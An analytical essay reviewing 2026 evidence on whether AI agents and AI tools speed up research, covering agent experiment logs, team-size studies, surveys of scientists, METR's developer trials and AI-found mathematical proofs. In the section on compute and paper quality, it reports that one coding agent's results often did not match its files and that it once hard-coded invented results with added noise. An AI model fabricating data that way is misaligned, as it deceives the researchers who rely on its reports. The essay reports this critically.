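*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) describes a single agent that spent about ten weeks trying to improve an unusually designed image classifier. The agent proposed one change at a time, edited the code, submitted a training job and stopped until the job finished. It kept the change if accuracy improved and undid it otherwise. People wrote the research brief and occasionally changed it, but the agent chose the experiments.

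| Measure | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 weeks (1,680 hours) |
| Jobs submitted | 150 |
| Runs of at least five minutes | 130 |
| Median length of those runs | 2.5 hours |
| Longest run | 6 days |
| Total chip time | 2,400 GPU-hours |
| Queueing or training | 90% of elapsed time |
| Agent activity | 10% of elapsed time |

If all the agent's activity was thinking, the removable share is 10%, and instant thinking would have made the project 1.11 times as fast.

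The share of time spent thinking may be far below 10%. In a typical cycle, according to the same paper, the agent edited the code in under a minute, and its other steps took seconds. At two minutes per job, 150 jobs would need five hours of thinking, or 0.3% of the ten weeks. Ten percent would be 168 hours, more than an hour per job. Interruptions may explain some of the difference, since the agent sometimes hit its provider's usage limits or ended its turn too early. Safdar and Saadeldin don't give timestamps for the separate steps, so their figures only suggest a share between 0.3% and 10%.

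The paper doesn't separate queueing from training either, but the GPU time limits how long each could have taken. The agent ran one job at a time, using one GPU in the early phases and two in the last. Even if every job had used two GPUs, 2,400 GPU-hours would have taken 1,200 hours, so training took at least 71% of the ten weeks. Queueing and training together took about 1,512 hours, so queueing took at most about 312 hours, or 19% of the ten weeks.

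Safdar and Saadeldin say that queueing was often the longest part of a cycle, which can still be true because a few very long runs made up most of the training time. For the figures to add up, jobs on two chips must have run for at least 888 hours. The last phase, in which the agent tried only 17 changes, therefore took more than half of the training time.

### How far each experiment depended on the last

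The paper lists 111 changes and whether the agent kept them. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are standard collections of labelled images.

| Phase | Images | Changes tried | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 15 |
| 1b, with access to research papers | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 8 |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 |
| 3 | ImageNet | 17 | 2 |
| All | | 111 | 35 |

The agent tested these changes one after another and could read every earlier result, so the serial depth was at most 111. But rejected changes did not stay in the code. If the agent learned nothing from them, it could have tested each change it kept at the same time as the rejected ones just before it. That would have taken 36 rounds, one for each change it kept and one for the six failures at the end.

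The true depth lies somewhere in between, because the agent did use some of its failures. For example, it raised the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model) until accuracy fell, then went back. But some of the 35 successes may not have depended on one another, so a different plan might have taken fewer than 36 rounds. Safdar and Saadeldin chose to run experiments one at a time because they wanted to know the effect of each change.

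The order of the results also shows how much depended on the agent's choices. The first change produced 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. Six of the 29 changes the agent tried later in phase 1 helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. It never recognised that it had run out of useful ideas of that kind. Progress resumed after people gave it access to research papers, allowed it to make larger changes to the code and rewrote its instructions. They did all three at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

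In the last phase, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different type of design, but then proposed another variation on the current one. Thinking faster would have saved minutes per experiment, but the agent might have saved days of training by following its own advice.

### Short runs and long runs

An agent's thought-bound share depends heavily on how long its experiments run. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent spends 5–10 minutes planning, 10–20 minutes writing and launching an experiment, 6–8 hours training a model, and 5–10 minutes interpreting the result. Thinking therefore takes 4–10% of the cycle. The time counted as thinking includes a brief trial run, which caught errors in 18% of the planned experiments before they could waste hours of training.

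Thinking takes a larger share of the time when runs are short. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had a team of agents improve the training of a small language model in five-minute runs. Using two chips instead of one cut the average time per experiment by a factor of 1.52, and using four cut it by a factor of 2.18. They explain that the speedups fell short of two and four because the agents' reasoning took as long as before.

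These figures give a rough thought-bound share without any timestamps. If a fraction *f* of the time per experiment stays fixed and the rest divides among *n* chips, the new time is

*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*

times the old one. For two chips this must equal 1/1.52, which gives *f* = 0.32. For four chips it must equal 1/2.18, which gives *f* = 0.28. So thinking took about 30% of the time on one chip, provided that nothing else stayed fixed. On four chips the same thinking would take about 60%. Instant thinking would then make the work about 2.5 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times on one chip.

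### Two systems at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) reports on agents that improved two parts of Amazon's system for recommending books. One iteration, meaning one proposed change and its test, took hours for the first part and minutes for the second.

| | Slow system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an iteration | 9–19 hours | 6–52 minutes |
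| Number of iterations | Over 60 in about ten weeks | Over 150 in three weeks |
| Time needed for 60 or 150 iterations | 540–1,140 hours | 15–130 hours |
| Share of the calendar | 32–68% | 3–26% |
| Reported waste | Technical faults ruined 18% of iterations | About 35% of iterations were unproductive |

The third and fourth rows are bounds that hold if each system ran one iteration at a time. They show that the fast system was idle for most of the three weeks. Between its runs, people checked the results and rewrote the agent's instructions, so human thinking or office hours may have delayed the work more than the experiments did. Chandran and colleagues don't divide the iterations into thinking and running time, so the thought-bound share can't be calculated for either system.

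Avoiding all the waste would have made the fast system about 1.5 times as productive per iteration and the slow one 1.2 times. Some of the waste was bad luck with equipment, but much of it came from poor decisions. The fast system's agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this didn't work. In another run, 11 iterations in a row failed because the evaluation program ran out of time, until a person stepped in. The agents also ignored how much computing time a run would take, treating a 15-hour run on several chips like a 30-minute test.

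For the slow system, Chandran and colleagues added a second agent that checked and rewrote the code before each run. On its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have made a job meant for eight chips run on one for over ten hours. The check added thinking time but could save most of a day.

### Better chips, but not better papers

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents would do better research with more computing power. The researchers first asked three agents to write 117 computer-science papers, giving them one Nvidia A6000 for the eight fields that needed AI chips. They then had one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, repeat the work in those fields on the much more powerful H100, with the same budget. The paper gives the number of H100s as one in one place and eight in another.

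AI reviewers, which could inspect the code and data, gave the original papers an average of 4.50 out of 10 and the new ones 4.26. Scores rose in three fields, fell in four and stayed the same in one. With only three papers per field, the decline could easily be chance, but the scores showed no consistent improvement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Codex was limited by its ability to design experiments. Their inspection of the original papers supports this, since they judged that 42% of Codex's papers in those eight fields had too little evidence. Codex had, for example, tested an idea on a single small dataset or run an experiment only once. A better chip lets an agent use more datasets and repeat runs, but the agent still has to plan them. Codex planned 5.7 experiments per paper on average, about half as many as Anthropic's Claude Code.

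The test can't show whether the H100 made the research faster, because it compared scores, not finishing times. It also doesn't contradict the AI researchers who told Forethought that running time would be the main constraint, because they were imagining copies of skilled staff, who would presumably know how to use more chips.

The logs of the original papers do include times. The agents averaged between 4.1 and 13.0 hours per paper, and experiments took 67–83% of that. The rest went mainly to finding an idea and writing the paper, so at least 17–33% of the time was limited by thinking. The true share must be higher, because the experiment stage also includes writing and debugging code.

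Moonshot AI's Kimi Code was the fastest of the three agents, but in 77% of its papers the reported results or methods didn't match its files. In one case it wrote predetermined results into the code and added random variation. An agent that invents its data spends almost no time waiting, so the thought-bound share measured from its log could be near 100%.

### More agents on the same problem

No one has yet tested exactly what Trammell proposed, which is to give successively larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, but several studies from 2026 come close. Gao and colleagues varied the size of their team of agents while keeping the compute for experiments constant.

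| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether molecules block a channel in heart cells (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how well coronavirus variants bind to human cells (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team never did best, and on the second task each increase in size made the result worse. This is some evidence that extra thinking can't easily replace experiments. But most of the figures come from single runs, and a poor method of coordination could have produced the same pattern.

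In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, but no better at training a small language model. On most tasks their progress slowed as they continued, and on one their results improved by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Teams that periodically cleared their agents' memory of earlier work did better on at least one task, which suggests that the agents had become stuck on their own ideas.

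Larger groups of agents can run experiments faster when they have the equipment. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that one agent completed 2.26 trials an hour and ten specialised agents completed 18.15, eight times as many. But trials that run at the same time can't build on one another's results, so progress may not have increased eightfold.

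*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured progress directly by timing how long agents took to teach robots a task. Each agent had its own robot. Going from one agent and one robot to eight of each cut the time to learn to push a block into place from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert pins from over 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes. The work therefore went about 2.5 times as fast with eight times the resources. Because robots were added along with agents, the test doesn't show how much extra agents alone would have helped.

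Xiao and colleagues also recorded the fraction of elapsed time in which a robot was running an experiment. This fraction fell as the team grew, because agents spent more time summarising one another's work. The robots were also idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model.

*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for predicting an agent team's performance from its size and the time available. In the formula, performance approaches a perfect score as the number of agents grows, however short the time. Using the formula therefore means assuming that enough agents can make up for any lack of time, which is the assumption Trammell wants to test.

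### From agents to people

A low share for agents doesn't mean that the same work would be world-bound for people. Agents already think quickly, so their logs show how much thinking time is left after a large speedup. If an agent's thought-bound share is *s* and a person would take *k* times as long to think, the person's share for the same experiments is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If people think a thirtieth as fast as the agent, a ratio taken from Forethought's interviews and not measured, Safdar and Saadeldin's range of 0.3% to 10% would become 8% to 77% for a person. The conversion widens the uncertainty from about 10 percentage points to about 69.

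People would probably also choose different experiments. Someone who needs a day to prepare a run has a reason to drop weak ideas that an agent could prepare in a minute and try. Of the 35 changes that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept, nine raised accuracy by 0.05 percentage points or less (at most five images in 10,000). Some of those gains were probably due to chance, and the researchers did not systematically repeat the runs to check. But people also spend time on small adjustments, and the study did not compare the agent with a human researcher working on the same problem.

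Agents can also save time by working overnight. A person who starts a ten-hour run at 6 p.m. loses no working time while it runs, but it finishes at 4 a.m. and they don't read the result until 9 a.m. An agent can start the next experiment at 4 a.m., which saves five hours even if the agent thinks no faster than the person.

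## What happened when people were given AI help

Most of the estimates so far come from dividing work into thinking and everything else, then calculating the effect of faster thinking. AI systems have now made some thinking easier for many researchers and engineers, so investigators can study what happened.

In principle this is a better test, because the result doesn't depend on how an investigator classifies meetings or draws a critical path. If AI speeds up a developer's coding but the code then waits for a reviewer, the finishing date includes the wait. It also reflects any changes people make to their plans because thinking takes less time. But most investigators have recorded hours of work instead of finishing dates, so their results are mainly evidence about the effort share. The results also show only the speedup that people actually got. A tool that halves the time for a quarter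 of the work shortens the whole by an eighth, even if all of the work is thinking.

AI help changes the quality of work as well as its speed, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts writing a one-page brief with figures from company filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both start from an AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks the draft, fixes the errors and finishes in 34 minutes. The other leaves the errors in and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst worked 15 times faster than by hand, but somebody else will have to deal with the errors.

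A fair comparison must therefore include errors as well as time. In another of Lijo's examples, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03) to deal with later.

Lijo also works out how long a sensible person would spend checking. Suppose that it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it, and 600 to deal with one that nobody caught. If a fraction *q* of drafts contain an error, the best checking time in minutes is about

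5 × ln(*q*/0.0085)

This gives 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error and less than one minute when 1% do. Someone who believed the rate was 1% when it was 10% would finish nearly 12 minutes sooner, but the extra missed errors would add an average of 46 minutes per brief later on. People who trust an AI system too much can therefore appear faster while slowing the work overall.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

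In September 2026, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. It combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models.

Nearly three quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time, an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) confirms that this average excludes everyone who reported no net saving. If those people neither gained nor lost time, the average for the whole group was about five hours a week.

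For someone who works 48 hours a week, saving 6.9 hours means doing what would otherwise have taken 55 hours, or working 1.14 times as fast. If all the savings came from thinking tasks such as analysis, coding and writing, those tasks must have made up at least 13% of the 55 hours. The true effort share is probably far higher, since AI did not reduce the time for these tasks to zero.

Time spent checking the AI's output may also reduce the saving. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking time hasn't already been subtracted from the 6.9 hours, someone who spends a quarter of it checking saves 5.2 hours.

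Chat logs record some of the same work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The logs don't include checking that scientists did elsewhere, such as reading a cited paper or repeating a measurement.

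About 44% of the scientists in the Google survey said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of them and shrunk for about 25%.

A growing backlog of untested ideas suggests that later stages limit how fast research goes. If a laboratory always has ideas waiting, its equipment never stands idle for lack of one, so having ideas faster doesn't produce results sooner. DeepTech gives the example of a group that used to think of ten promising experiments a month and carry out eight. With AI it thinks of 100 but can carry out only ten, so it gets 25% more results while its backlog grows by 90 ideas a month. A laboratory with a shrinking backlog is testing ideas faster than it has them, and if that continues it will eventually have to wait for new ones.

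The survey can't establish how strongly the later stages hold research back. Suppose two laboratories each had 10 ideas and ran 10 tests a month before they used AI. The first now has 12 ideas a month and still runs 10 tests. The second has 100 ideas and runs 20 tests, because AI also helps it plan and analyse experiments. Both would report a growing backlog, although AI has doubled the number of results only at the second.

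A later stage isn't necessarily world-bound either. When the survey asked what held research back most, physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer, but only 24% of scientists chose them (30% in the physical sciences and engineering). An economist with a backlog may need more time to analyse data. Backlogs might also have grown even without AI, for example in laboratories that lost staff, and the survey had no comparison group to test this. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

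Extra ideas can still be valuable when they lengthen the backlog. Testing the best ten of 100 ideas could be worth far more than testing eight of ten, provided someone can tell which are best. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a selection problem, in which the choice should depend on an idea's plausibility, its cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Codreanu expects AI to help with such choices, but told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. About half the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so some may have filled their backlogs with ideas that are easy to think of but not very valuable.

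OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected it to come sooner with AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). These are expectations, and people can misjudge AI's effect even on work they have just finished.

### Developers who were slower than they thought

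In early 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, compared software developers' impressions with the hours they recorded. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They paid the developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took an average of two hours each.

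The developers described each task before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't redefine a task to suit the tool. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
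| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers thought AI had cut the time they spent by a fifth, but it had increased it by about that much. The size of the increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% for the typical task and 24% in total hours. The developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so the data can't show which tasks AI sped up. They are compatible with AI having helped on anything from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

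Becker and colleagues counted the hours developers worked on a task, both before and after a colleague reviewed the code, but not the time the code waited for review. Their result is therefore a change in working time, not elapsed time.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. The researchers labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of recordings from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time, and waiting for the AI took 4%. The screen was also inactive somewhat more often. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

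If those percentages held for all the tasks, work that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including 11 minutes of reviewing and five of waiting. Instant answers would have cut the total only to 114 minutes, which is still longer than without AI. The quality of the AI's thinking seems to have mattered more than its speed in this trial, because more reliable answers could have saved much of the reviewing and some of the prompting.

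The developers also knew their projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The researchers expected that AI might speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, it published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

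| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, but both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

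A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the long task to avoid the risk of having to do it by hand, the trial will show no saving. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

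*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) looks for such differences in the data METR did collect. It estimates an overall speedup of 6%, and speedups of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers, using some assumptions deliberately chosen to favor high speedups.

Newer tools also made working time harder to define. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, so they didn't know how many hours to report for each. If an agent takes an hour but needs only five minutes of the developer's attention, the saving in effort is much larger than the saving in elapsed time. Others said that work done with AI differed in quality, for example in how many tests they wrote, so AI might have improved the result even when it saved no time.

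Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

Both kinds of answer can be right if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Imagine a researcher who spends 30 hours a week on ordinary work and ten using AI to build interactive charts. Building the charts by hand would have taken 90 hours, so the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, three times as long. But if the charts are only worth as much as 30 hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 60 hours, or 1.5 times as much as a 40-hour week of ordinary work. The lower figure is usually better for estimating how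 much sooner a project will finish, because the researcher wouldn't have spent 90 hours building the charts by hand.

The lower figures may still be too high. METR reviewed the seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the questions about value. It could see public results from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were losing time with it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the difference is a reason for caution. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed responded, and those who liked AI may have been more likely to answer.

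### Faster coding at Google DeepMind

AI companies use their own tools heavily, so a large effect on research speed should appear there early. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

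Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, a faster pace than before, and that AI helped with design, tuning, training data and debugging.

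The two accounts may describe different things. A company can release models more often without improving their capability faster, for example by launching several versions of one design. The interview also covers models that came out after the October report. Steady progress also doesn't prove that AI had no effect. If improvements had become harder to find, and progress would otherwise have slowed by a fifth, a 1.25-fold speedup from AI would have kept it steady. Nobody outside the company can test this, because they can't observe how fast Google DeepMind would have progressed without AI.

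A small effect would be unsurprising even if AI wrote all the code. In the hypothetical ten-day machine-learning experiment discussed earlier, coding takes two days. Instant coding would make the experiment 1.25 times as fast, or less if more researchers then queued for the same chips. The October report is therefore evidence against a large speedup from AI coding, but it doesn't rule out a large speedup from AI that also chooses better experiments.

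### Mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for a culture to grow or a workshop to make a part, so almost none of their work is limited by physical processes. If making thinking easier speeds up research in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had worked on it for 35 years. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) gives some of the dates. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, eight days after the models found the proof. The dates don't show how long the models had been searching.

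The search itself still needs chips. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large team of AI agents running on the most advanced models. That was expensive, so even in pure mathematics someone has to decide how much computing a problem is worth. But unlike a training run that the thinker has to wait for, this computing does the thinking, so faster models would shorten it.

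Reading the results has become a slower step. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

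About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If a specialist needed two days to check each of the other 400 or so, the job would take about 800 working days, or a week for 160 specialists. AI could do much of this checking too. However, a Lean proof doesn't by itself help anyone understand why a theorem is true or use the method on another problem. According to DeepTech, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to a surplus, and may suffer from indigestion.

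STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Even with the limit, the public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as at earlier conferences. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a proposal from a group of faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them.

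How much AI has sped up mathematics therefore depends on when a project counts as finished. Suppose a proof takes 100 weeks to find and another 20 for other mathematicians to absorb. If AI finds it in one week, the proof exists 100 times sooner, but mathematicians can build on it only 5.7 times sooner, after 21 weeks instead of 120. The 20 weeks of absorption are still thought-bound, and they remain because the readers think at their old speed. Absorption could take longer if many more proofs arrive at once. A mathematician who only needs to know that the theorem is true can use it immediately.

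### More output and more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing more research can fail to speed up progress, or even slow it down. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the measures of progress they review have stayed level or fallen. For example, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015.

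Narayanan and Kapoor explain this partly by the limit on how many papers scientists can read. When a field publishes far more, readers concentrate on already famous work, and unusual ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities make this worse by rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread errors, because scientists often lack the skills to test software and journals rarely check it. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

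In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but they took 19% longer. An investigator who measured productivity by counting lines would have wrongly concluded that AI made them more productive.

However, the historical evidence is weaker than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every measure of progress has flaws. One citation-based measure of disruptive work doesn't rate AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as disruptive. Nobel committees may also have become slower to recognise discoveries. Progress may have slowed because the remaining problems are harder, in which case publishing fewer papers wouldn't have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains at most part of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening new fields with easy problems.

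AI can also help with the bottleneck itself. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can improve the choice of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with far more hypotheses than a person could. That would reduce the number of rounds of experiments, which matters more in drug design than speeding up the thinking in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find mistakes in published papers, though they think journals and funders would have to reward such work before it made much difference.

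Their argument is a convincing warning against measuring AI's effect by counting papers, hypotheses or lines of code, but it is less convincing where people agreed on the goal before AI reached it. The proof of local smoothing also implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, and mathematicians had wanted those results for decades. Counting papers would give that proof the same weight as a minor variation on an old theorem.
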